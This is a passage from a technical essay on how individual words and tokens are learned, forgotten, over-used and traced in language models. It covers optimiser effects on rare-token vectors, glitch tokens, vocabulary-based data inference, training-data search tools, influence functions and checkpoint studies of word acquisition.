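Those decreases should be negligible for a word that is already improbable, but Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that a common training algorithm called Adam makes them much larger. Adam divides each parameter's gradient, the signal that says how to change it, by the gradient's typical recent size. If the gradient g keeps the same sign, the update is roughly

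update ≈ η · g / (|g| + ε)

where η is the step size and ε is a small constant, usually 0.00000001. With a gradient of one millionth, the update is 0.99η, nearly as large as for a parameter with a strong gradient. If ε is 0.0001 instead, the update shrinks to about 0.01η.

Han and colleagues tested this by training several open models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measuring how much worse they became at predicting English and code. In five of the models, they froze the part of the output vectors with the smallest gradients, which mostly belongs to tokens that are rare in the new text. This prevented 31% to 51% of the deterioration without slowing how quickly the models learned Korean. Freezing the corresponding part of the input vectors made almost no difference. Raising ε only for the output vectors prevented 39% to 68% of the deterioration in seven models with up to 12 billion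 parameters.

These results support MiniMax's explanation, but they concern prediction in general, not the loss of particular words. The effect also depends on how much of the vocabulary the new text leaves out. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, most of the damage was outside the output vectors. Changing those vectors back after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, so copying the old vector for "Jiaqi" back into MiniMax's model might not have restored the name.

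### The repair, and Russian in Japanese answers

MiniMax ranked the whole vocabulary by how far each output vector had moved. Japanese expressions, many of them typical of blogs, made up more than 40% of the tokens that had changed most. The others included typesetting commands, Wikipedia template names and Chinese spam. Users had already complained that M2.5 sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese conversations. MiniMax suspected that the output vectors of neglected Japanese tokens had drifted, causing the model to confuse them with tokens from other languages.

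The repair gave every token some practice. MiniMax shuffled the vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, divided it into lists of about 8,000, and asked the model to repeat each list exactly. Twenty-five lists cover the vocabulary once, so about 500 such conversations made the model write each token at least 20 times. MiniMax then compared a model trained on standard SFT data with one that also had these conversations:

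| Measure | Standard SFT | With repetition data |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors with a similarity to the base model below 0.95 | 9,805 | 0 |
| Russian characters in answers to a Japanese question about New Year's money | 47% | 1% |
| Russian characters in answers to a Japanese question about a shrine on Mount Fuji | 5% | 1% |
| Chinese characters in stories requested in Korean | 49% | 38% |
| Tests of individual words passed | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

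A similarity of 1 means the vector still points in the same direction. With standard SFT, 29.7% of Japanese tokens fell below 0.95, compared with 3% to 5% in the other languages MiniMax measured.

Since the added conversations were the only planned difference between the models, this is good evidence that neglect caused the failures. Some of the word tests are less convincing because the model has to repeat a word, which the added conversations trained it to do. The question about the band's leader is a fairer test, and the repaired model answered it correctly. Each language figure comes from 100 answers to a single prompt, and the difference between 47% and 5% shows how much the prompt matters.

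The Korean result is unclear because MiniMax's table gives 49% for the standard model, but its text gives 30%. If 30% is correct, the repaired model is slightly worse. MiniMax suspects that the problem in Korean comes from training examples that mix Korean and Chinese. That fits the measurements, since only 3.3% of Korean tokens had fallen below 0.95.

### Tokens that were never properly learned

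A token can also be almost entirely absent from the training text, including the pretraining text. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample differs from the text that later trains the model, some tokens get hardly any training. These "glitch tokens" can cause strange output. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2.

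*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these tokens without access to the training data. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input vector of a token that never appears, so the tokens with the shortest vectors are likely candidates. Length is a poor guide in models that use the same vectors for input and output, so for these Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point in a similar direction.

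They then test the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They use three prompts that repeat the token or ask about it, worded so that a model would almost certainly include a normal token in its reply. If the model always gives the token a probability below 1%, they count it as under-trained. In most models, this test confirmed that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

The developers of the open model OLMo v1.7 could supply the number of times each token occurred in training, which allowed a direct check. The counts correlated strongly with the vectors, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran their prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and found 191 that failed. Testing only the most suspicious 2% had found 175, so it missed about one in twelve.

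Models that share a vocabulary can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens, depending on their training text. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same collection used to build its vocabulary, and it had only ten confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 used that vocabulary with different training text and had more than 170. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in two later models that used GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

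Checking the length of input vectors would not have revealed the problem with "Jiaqi", because SFT left its input vector almost unchanged. Finding forgotten tokens requires comparing output vectors between checkpoints, or asking the finished model to write each token.

Glitch tokens still occur in recent models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary failed in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's because Tang and colleagues also counted a token as failing if the model could not spell it or count its characters. One model mistook "fortawesome", an icon library, for a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues found that replacing a glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text fixed 85% of the failures on average.

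Developers can prevent some of these failures by counting how often each token occurs in the training text before training begins. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model and reports that many of the model's 131,072 tokens did not occur in its training text. Some of these tokens were Indian numerals, which were missing because the Indian-language text used the digits 0 to 9 instead. Others represented tabs and Windows line endings, which an earlier clean-up of the code had removed.

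### What a vocabulary reveals about its source text

Because byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair, the order of the merges is a record of the text behind the vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this to estimate how much of that text came from each language or type of source. At each step t, the pair that was merged, m, must have been at least as frequent as any other pair p:

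Σ α_i · c_i(m, t) ≥ Σ α_i · c_i(p, t)

Here α_i is the unknown share of source i, and c_i is how often a pair occurs in a sample from that source after the earlier merges. Suppose one pair occurs 50 times in a sample of English and 10 times in an equal amount of code, while a second pair occurs 0 times in the English and 80 times in the code. If the vocabulary lists the first pair earlier, English must make up at least 58% of the text. Thousands of such conditions narrow the range of possible shares.

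The method recovered known mixtures accurately in tests. It estimated that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary was in languages other than English, and that 63% of the text used to build GPT-3.5's was code. OpenAI may have used a different mixture to train the models themselves.

GPT-4o's vocabulary, which o3 and GPT-5 also use, contains a lot of spam. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified 46.6% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters as pollution, mostly from gambling and pornographic sites. GPT-4o could repeat only 54.2% of the polluted tokens, but 96.0% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the polluted tokens were neglected in later training, as happened with "Jiaqi". But GPT-4o also explained only 43.7% of them correctly, whereas MiniMax's model still understood "Jiaqi".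 Many of the spam tokens were therefore probably poorly trained from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how often a token occurred from its position in the vocabulary, since more frequent tokens generally come earlier. They concluded that the name of a pornographic actress appeared about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". But the two tokens are at positions 185,946 and 188,633, so their frequencies should be nearly equal. The formula also weights tokens by length, which would account for almost all of the difference, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

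OpenAI's release of gpt-oss made it possible to examine the vectors for this vocabulary as well. A forum user found 936 tokens with very short vectors, nearly all of them reserved tokens or bytes that don't occur in valid text. Many Chinese spam tokens had long vectors, which suggested they had appeared in training. Another user objected that a vector's length depends on several factors, including training details that OpenAI has not published.

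A second test avoided this problem. The first user asked GPT-5 to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. It translated 18 correctly every time and never translated 19 correctly. A model receives such a token as a single unit and can't work out its meaning from the characters, so consistent success is strong evidence that the token occurred in GPT-5's training text, though it doesn't show where that text came from. The success rate rose with the number of search results for the phrase on the code-sharing site GitHub (rank correlation 0.448), but phrases common there may be common elsewhere too.

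The same reasoning applies to " marinade", which is a single token in this vocabulary. The string must have been common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, though not necessarily in many documents. Land and Bartolo, for example, traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to single files. Two of o3's other odd words, " disclaim" and " overshadow", are at positions 177,083 and 183,289 of about 200,000, as expected for uncommon words.

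None of this explains why o3 overuses these words. Its vocabulary was fixed before pretraining, but the words became common only during reinforcement learning. The o3 study did not find them in gpt-oss-120B, which has the same tokens for them. Being a single token may make a word easier to overuse, because training has to raise only one score, but nearly all other tokens have the same advantage and don't become verbal tics.

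## Finding where a phrase entered the training text

A model's vocabulary shows which strings were common in a sample of text, but not which documents contained them. A nonsense phrase is easier to trace to a document than an ordinary word, because few people write it independently. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique but appears in about two dozen scientific papers.

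### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and posted a comment about it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on flawed research. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several other papers, most with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959. In that article, "vegetative" in the left column is opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page would join them.

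Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch article proposed a different origin. In Persian script, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a slip turns scanning electron microscopy, a standard technique, into the nonsense phrase.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) concluded in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that both errors happened. They found the scanning error in two articles from the 1950s, and the phrase itself in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The translation slip better explains the Iranian papers, because it produces the phrase where an author would name a microscope.

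Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete, to see which had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 consistently produced it, but the earlier models GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers then compared what is known about each model's training text and identified Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

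This is plausible, since GPT-3 trained on text from Common Crawl and GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 may have trained on the phrase without memorising it. The test also can't show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the scanned articles or the Iranian papers, because both existed before OpenAI released the model in 2020. And a model that correctly completes a passage from its training text may never use the phrase anywhere else.

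A search of GPT-3's training text could answer most of these questions, but OpenAI has not released it. Common Crawl is public, but it contains millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process. Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct some of the private datasets.

### Searching trillions of tokens for an exact match

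A search engine called infini-gram can count a phrase in more than a trillion tokens in a fraction of a second. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes the index that makes this possible, a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one token to the end of the text, so a text has as many suffixes as tokens. The program sorts them alphabetically. For "to be or not to be", the result is:

| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Position of its first token |
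|---|---|
| be | 6 |
| be or not to be | 2 |
| not to be | 4 |
| or not to be | 3 |
| to be | 5 |
| to be or not to be | 1 |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "To be" starts the last two suffixes, so it occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. To find the first and last match in a large index, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the match, and repeats. Finding one entry among 4.6 trillion takes about 42 steps. The distance between the first and last match gives the count, so the program doesn't have to read the matches in between.

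The index stores only the position of each suffix. The index and the text together take seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens. On RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Anyone can search the indexes listed on infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page. They include the full training data of three of the Allen Institute's models from the Olmo 2 generation, as well as C4, a cleaned version of a Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. A count in C4 would show whether "vegetative electron microscopy" was on the crawled web shortly before GPT-3. It would not prove that OpenAI used those pages, and Snoswell and colleagues don't report doing this search.

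### From a model's answer to the training text

Users of infini-gram have to know which phrase to look for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a model's answer and finds the parts that also occur in the model's training text. For each position in the answer, the program looks up where the text from there onward would fall in the sorted index. A single lookup is enough because the longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. The program then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

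Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting, so OLMoTrace keeps only the least probable ones, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It estimates a match's probability by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens, so it tends to keep long matches and those with rare words. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula for word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens and the slowest part of the process took 4.46 seconds.

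*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining text ended in December 2022. A search with OLMoTrace found the later date in post-training examples, and the developers removed such dates from the corresponding data for their 32-billion-parameter model. Liu doesn't report whether the larger model avoided the mistake.

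OLMoTrace is less useful for a single overused word. A word that appears 0.5 times per million tokens has an estimated probability of 0.0000005. A phrase of four common words that each make up 1% of the text has a probability of 0.00000001, which is 50 times smaller, so the program would select the phrase over the word. The rare word will usually be part of a longer match anyway, and the program will retrieve documents that contain the longer match.

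For a single word, it is better to count matches with infini-gram and to separate the stages of training. The data from after mid-training makes up only 1.6 billion of Olmo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens. Even if a word were ten times as frequent in this data as in pretraining, a random sample of ten matches would have only about a 3% chance of including one from it. Infini-gram has one index for the pretraining text and another for all stages, so subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of matches in the stages after pretraining.

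### What can be searched in Olmo 3

OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3 on the Allen Institute's website. Infini-gram's list of public indexes does not include the model, so counting a word requires downloading the data for each stage:

| Stage | Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text |
| Mid-training | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens, including instructions and reasoning traces |
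| Training on long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci SFT | Requests with complete answers |
| Preference training | Dolci DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci RL | Prompts |

An ordinary program can scan the fine-tuning and preference data without a special index. If a word is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, preference training probably made the model use it more.

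The reinforcement learning data is much less informative. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as a set of prompts, and the model wrote the rollouts itself during training. If a word spread through rollouts, as o3's odd words apparently did, it may not appear in the prompts, and finding it would require sampling from the model's checkpoints.

For pretraining, the release includes both the mix the model trained on and the larger pool of nine trillion tokens from which the developers drew it. A match in the pool may therefore come from a document the model never read. The release also includes a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less storage. A word that occurs 0.5 times per million tokens should appear about 75,000 times in the sample, but a phrase that occurs only 20 times in the full mix would be missing from a random sample of this size about 60% of the time.

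### Estimating which documents changed a prediction

Even a complete search can't show which of thousands of matching documents influenced the model. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, retrain the model and measure how its prediction changes, then repeat this for every document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

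influence of document z on prediction q = g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here g_z is the gradient for the document, a list of numbers describing how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that document. The gradient g_q does the same for the prediction being studied, such as "delves" after "This study". If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update that makes the document more probable also makes "delves" more probable.

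H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error on all the training text curves as the parameters change. If the error curves sharply along one parameter, removing a single document hardly changes that parameter, because even a small change would noticeably raise the error on the rest of the text. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the curvature is 1 for both parameters, the influence is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the curvature is 4 for the second parameter, its contribution falls from 2 to 0.5, and the influence is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

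The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models. It also measures the effect of removing only one document at a time. This is a serious limitation for words, because removing one of 10,000 documents that contain "delve" may change almost nothing, while removing all of them could change a great deal. No one can calculate H exactly for a large model, so researchers use approximations. The simplest, GradSim, ignores H, while K-FAC and TrackStar estimate it in different ways.

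Researchers also disagree about what "influential" means. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that some rank documents by the size of the score and others by whether the document helped or harmed the prediction. The top document in a ranking by score size alone could be one that made "delve" less likely.

### Whether influential documents contain the word

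To test influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, so a good method should rank them among the most influential.

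For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, though many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant, such as those resembling "the boy hurt his knee". Almost all the retrieved sentences that did contain a reflexive had the same one as the test sentence. With expressions such as "at all" and "anymore", about 30% of the matching sentences contained a different expression of the same type.

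Influential sentences for facts contained the expected words less often. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named only one. This may not be a failure of the method, because sentences that name only Paris are much more common than those that name both and may well help a model learn the fact. But some high scores look like artefacts. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to a scaling step that gives a single name more weight in a short text.

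Causal evidence also suggests that sentences without the expected words can affect what a model learns. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and co-workers on 15 grammatical constructions. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

Plain word matching is still hard to beat in some cases. BM25 found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three constructions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 was also ahead on some tests and behind on others in earlier comparisons. It also reports that methods perform worse when several documents repeat the same information or when the data contains distracting documents. An overused word is likely to cause both problems,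 since many documents contain it and most of them use it normally.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared a document's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For reflexives and for expressions like "anymore", ranking documents by the correct sentence alone did not work well enough. Someone studying "delve" could similarly compare "This study delves into" with "This study looks into", which would cancel out the influence of documents that just make scientific prose more likely. But the tests covered grammar and facts in small models, and they did not examine whether a document came early or late in training.

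### What a search can miss or miscount

GPT-3.5 wrote "delves" almost ten times as often as "delve" in its abstracts, so a search for "delve" misses most of its uses of the word. Infini-gram users can join several forms with OR, but they have to list each one.

Infini-gram also matches tokens instead of letters. According to its documentation, a search for "a" counts the word "a", not every letter a. The program splits text into tokens using Llama 2's vocabulary, so its tokens differ from those of other models. A search for "overshadow" will count "overshadowed" if the program splits it into "over", "shadow" and "ed", but not if "overshadowed" has its own token. A word may also have a different token after an opening quotation mark than after a space.

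Infini-gram mini, a related tool, avoids this problem by searching for characters. Its *API Endpoint* page lists seven monthly Common Crawl archives from January to July 2025, among other collections. A search for "goblin" includes "goblins", but also "hobgoblin". Adding a space before the word excludes "hobgoblin", but it also excludes any "goblin" that follows a quotation mark or starts a line. The search is case-sensitive, so "Goblin" needs a separate count.

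Duplicates make it hard to tell from the number of matches how many times a model trained on a phrase. A sentence in a website's footer can appear on thousands of pages, so a high count may come from a single author. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from Olmo 3's pretraining text but then repeated some of the documents they rated highly, so the number of different documents containing a word is smaller than the number of times the model trained on it. For Olmo 2, the index behind OLMoTrace leaves out mid-training sources that had already appeared in pretraining. The subtraction described above therefore underestimates how often a word occurs in the later stages of training, where text tends to have more effect.

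Whether an error appears can also depend on which version of a document someone searches. "Vegetative electron microscopy" comes from a faulty machine reading of the 1959 article and does not occur in the printed version. A Retraction Watch reader found the phrase in a 2020 paper, but another noticed that it was only in the web version of the abstract. Searches should therefore use the processed text that the model trained on. Olmo 3's data includes millions of academic PDFs that software converted to text, and a mistake in that conversion could create a false phrase or split a real word.

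Small changes can hide the source of a longer passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace performed better than the comparison method on passages of seven tokens, but scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each changed name interrupted the match. When a phrase has variants, searching for a short, distinctive part is therefore safer than searching for a whole sentence.

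The matching document may also come from another model, as Olmo 3's reasoning examples did. Ettinger and colleagues built these partly on open datasets such as OpenThoughts3 and Nvidia's Nemotron collection. If an overused word appears there, it often can't be traced further because the earlier model's training data is private.

Newer web text also contains articles about models' overused words. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter removing every page with "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete their own article. A search for "delve" in a 2025 crawl will find scientific abstracts written with ChatGPT, complaints about those abstracts, and ordinary uses of the word. The Pile, a 2020 collection that infini-gram mini also covers, would provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. However, the two collections contain different kinds of text, so only a large difference in the word's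 frequency would be informative.

### From a match to a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer. A match for a real English word is very weak evidence, because a word that people use 0.5 times per million tokens would appear about three million times in Olmo 3's pretraining text, whether or not the model overuses it. A better clue is an unusually high rate in one part of the data, such as the fine-tuning examples that OpenAI searched for "goblin".

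Retraining a model without the matching documents is the most direct test, but the results can also be hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported well enough. A new model trained without the supporting sentences failed on 261 of those facts but still got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. So if a model keeps overusing a word after the matching documents are removed, those documents may still have contributed to the overuse.

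How long the test takes depends on where the matches are. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days, while fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine days. Removing the fine-tuning examples that contain "serendipity" would mean repeating only the last three stages. Removing matches from the pretraining text would mean training the whole model again.

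## Following a word across checkpoints, and the design of a word-birth study

Searching the training text can show where a word occurs, but finding out when the model began to use it requires following the word through a series of checkpoints. Researchers have already done a similar study with a child.

### One child's first words

Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, tried to predict when a boy would first say each of his words. Eleven cameras and 14 microphones in the ceilings of his family's home recorded for about ten hours a day. Nearly 70 people helped to transcribe the recordings made when he was 9 to 24 months old, and the transcripts contained about eight million words spoken by the boy and the adults around him. Roy and colleagues dated his first use of each of the 679 different words he said in that time, accepting childish forms such as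 "gaga" for "water" if the meaning was clear.

They then compared these dates with properties of each word and of the adult speech that contained it before the boy first said it:

| Property of the word | Correlation with the boy's age at first use |
|---|---|
| Length in speech sounds | 0.25 |
| Average length of the adults' sentences containing it | 0.19 |
| Frequency in the adults' speech | −0.18 |
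| Distinctiveness of the places where adults said it | −0.40 |
| Distinctiveness of the times of day | −0.34 |
| Distinctiveness of the topics of conversation | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means the boy said such words earlier. Place was the strongest predictor. Adults tended to say "fish" and "kick" in particular parts of the house, but said "with" everywhere.

The measure of distinctiveness compares where adults said a word, p, with where they spoke in general, q:

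D = Σ p_i · log₂(p_i / q_i)

Suppose adults do 25% of their talking in the kitchen but say "breakfast" there 80% of the time. Then D is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.75), or about 0.96 bits. A word with the same pattern as all other speech would score zero. A word with only a few recorded uses can look distinctive by chance, so Roy and colleagues also subtracted the part of the score that frequency alone would predict.

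A correlation of −0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation in the boy's ages at first use, and frequency accounts for about 3%. The study covers one child and can't show that distinctive places caused him to learn words earlier. Place and time have no obvious equivalent for a language model, but topic does. A researcher could calculate how far the documents that contain "marinade" differ in topic from the rest of the training text.

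### When a model acquires a word

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) applied the idea of the age at which a word is learned to language models. This is a different Chang from the one whose team planted invented facts in pretraining. Chang and Bergen trained four small models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and followed 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report their children's vocabulary.

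For each word, they collected up to 512 sentences that the models had not trained on. At about 200 points in training, they measured the word's average surprisal in those sentences, which is high when the model considers the word unlikely. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the age of acquisition as the training step at which the curve crosses a cut-off:

cut-off = (surprisal by pure chance + lowest surprisal reached) / 2

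In one model, the word "for" started at 14.9 bits and eventually reached 4.4, so the cut-off, halfway between them, was 9.65 bits. At that point, the model gave "for" a probability of about one in 800 where a person had written it. The halfway mark imitates research on children, in which a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of them say it.

Frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' ages of acquisition, compared with 1% in children. The models learned "the" and "with" among their first words and "giraffe" and "zebra" among their last, whereas the children started with words such as "ball" and "woof". The figure for children relies on transcripts of speech to other children, which could understate the importance of frequency. But frequency explained only slightly more in Roy and colleagues' study, which recorded what the boy himself could hear.

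*Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) still dates words in this way, for models that predict a description of an action from the scenes before and after it. A finished model can't replace the checkpoints. Chang and Bergen found that a word's final surprisal correlates strongly with its age of acquisition (0.88 to 0.92), but mainly because both depend on frequency. After they adjusted for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

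This kind of age has a serious gap for overused words, because it is based on sentences in which a person wrote the word. A model that wrote "marinade" everywhere would score very well. The age shows when a model has learned where a word belongs, but to date the overuse, researchers would also have to measure the word's probability in places where people write something else.

Models and children also differ in how their learning changes over time. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. Frank, who also worked on the study of the boy, describes a child's ability to produce words as

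ability = baseline + κ · log(age)

plus a constant. If κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds grow about 1,550-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after a trip to the zoo.

In GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding value was around 1. These models didn't get better at learning new words as they trained. Each doubling of the text produced about the same proportional improvement, so a study of models should compare words with 1, 2, 4 and 8 exposures rather than 1, 2, 3 and 4. But Frank's models were small, and the result may not hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

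### Phases that most models share

A rare word's probability changes a lot early in training for reasons that are not specific to that word. Chang and Bergen found that their models first predicted each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of context. The probability of "lollipop" fell below chance for a while because the word is rarer than the average token. The models then began to use the previous word, and only later more of the context.

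In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order in 1,418 checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two designs that differ from the usual transformer. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the probability each checkpoint gave to a word from three things: the word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context.

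In the first phase, the influence of frequency rises sharply. In the second, it falls while the influence of the preceding four words grows. In the third, the changes level off. The three predictors together explained up to 98% of the variation around the peak of the first phase. The figure later fell but stayed above 50%, even in the largest models. The models also continued to give frequent words somewhat more probability than the preceding words justified.

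These phases end early. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the output vectors of words in a small model from Pythia, a family of open models built for studying training. All 35 categories of meaning it tested were detectable in these vectors by step 1,000. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million tokens. They could not date this in Olmo 3 because its developers have released no checkpoints from early enough in training.

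If "marinade" becomes more likely during these phases, the same probably happens to every word of similar frequency. Only a difference from those words would be evidence about "marinade" itself.

### Texts that come back

A model can also appear to forget a text and then reproduce it later without having trained on it again. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Memories*, looked for texts that occurred only once during a stretch of training. They prompted checkpoints of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, with the first 32 tokens of each text and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real next 64 tokens.

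The edit counts rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. Some texts that Pythia got almost entirely wrong at step 10,000 came back nearly word for word within the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues suspected that the texts had still been in the model's parameters, and that further training had only made the model able to produce them again. They tested this by adding small random changes to the parameters at step 10,000, with 200 attempts for each text. The best attempt often recovered texts that later came back in ordinary training, but it didn't recover texts that stayed forgotten or texts the model had not trained on yet.

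That control makes the explanation plausible, but some of the texts may not have been as rare as they looked. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as a repeat only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the original. One of their examples is a Creative Commons licence notice whose wording is standard in open-access papers, so the model had probably trained on many similar notices. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) also reports a checkpoint defect for Pythia-1B, so the test is worth repeating on a different model size.

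If the finding holds for single words, a model may first use a word long after training on the text that taught it. The word's probability would be a better guide than the model's output to whether the model has learned it, because the texts that the model later got right had been unusually probable even while it was getting them wrong.

### How often a word appears in training

Suppose people write "marinade" once per million tokens. A batch of four million tokens then contains about four uses, and only about one batch in 50 contains none. The word almost certainly first appears in the first or second batch, when the model still produces gibberish. The same is true of every word about as common, so when a word first appears can't explain why a model overuses one of them.

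A string that occurs 100 times in 5 trillion tokens is very different. The text fills 1.25 million batches, so the string appears about once in 12,500 batches. The table assumes that the developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 batches:

| Uses in 5 trillion tokens | Uses per million tokens | Average number of batches per use | Average number of uses between two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
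| 5,000 | 0.001 | 250 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 12,500 | 0.08 |

If a word's 100 uses appear in random order in the training data, only about one use in 13 falls between the same two checkpoints as another. Researchers could therefore measure the model before and after most individual uses.

Checkpoint spacing depends on the model. *Pythia* (2023) describes 154 checkpoints, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000th step. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the 10-billionth token falls in step 4,769, between the checkpoints for steps 4,000 and 5,000. But Pythia's training run covers only about 300 billion tokens, in which a string as rare as the one above would appear about six times.

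The words that models overuse are far too common for their exposures to be dated. Dating works only for strings so rare that a model is unlikely to overuse them. Planting words in the training text avoids this problem, but it can't show what happened to a word that was already there.

When a word is too common to date as a whole, a study could date a particular use of it instead. "Marinade" may occur five million times in the training text, but perhaps only 100 of those are in notes on a mathematics or science problem that has nothing to do with cooking. Those 100 uses could be dated, and they would also be more relevant to o3's reasoning traces than the uses in recipes.

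New words are another possibility, because they are rare at first and someone has often recorded when they appeared. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words with a known year of first appearance. Models did better on words with more mentions in a collection of documents. Even after adjustment for the number of mentions, they scored about 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year of a word's age. But the documents were not the models' training text, so the models may have seen older words more often than the count suggests.

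### A proposed study of word births

No one appears to have followed an overused word from a model's first exposure to it to the model's habitual use of it. The study proposed here combines published methods, but no one has tested the combination.

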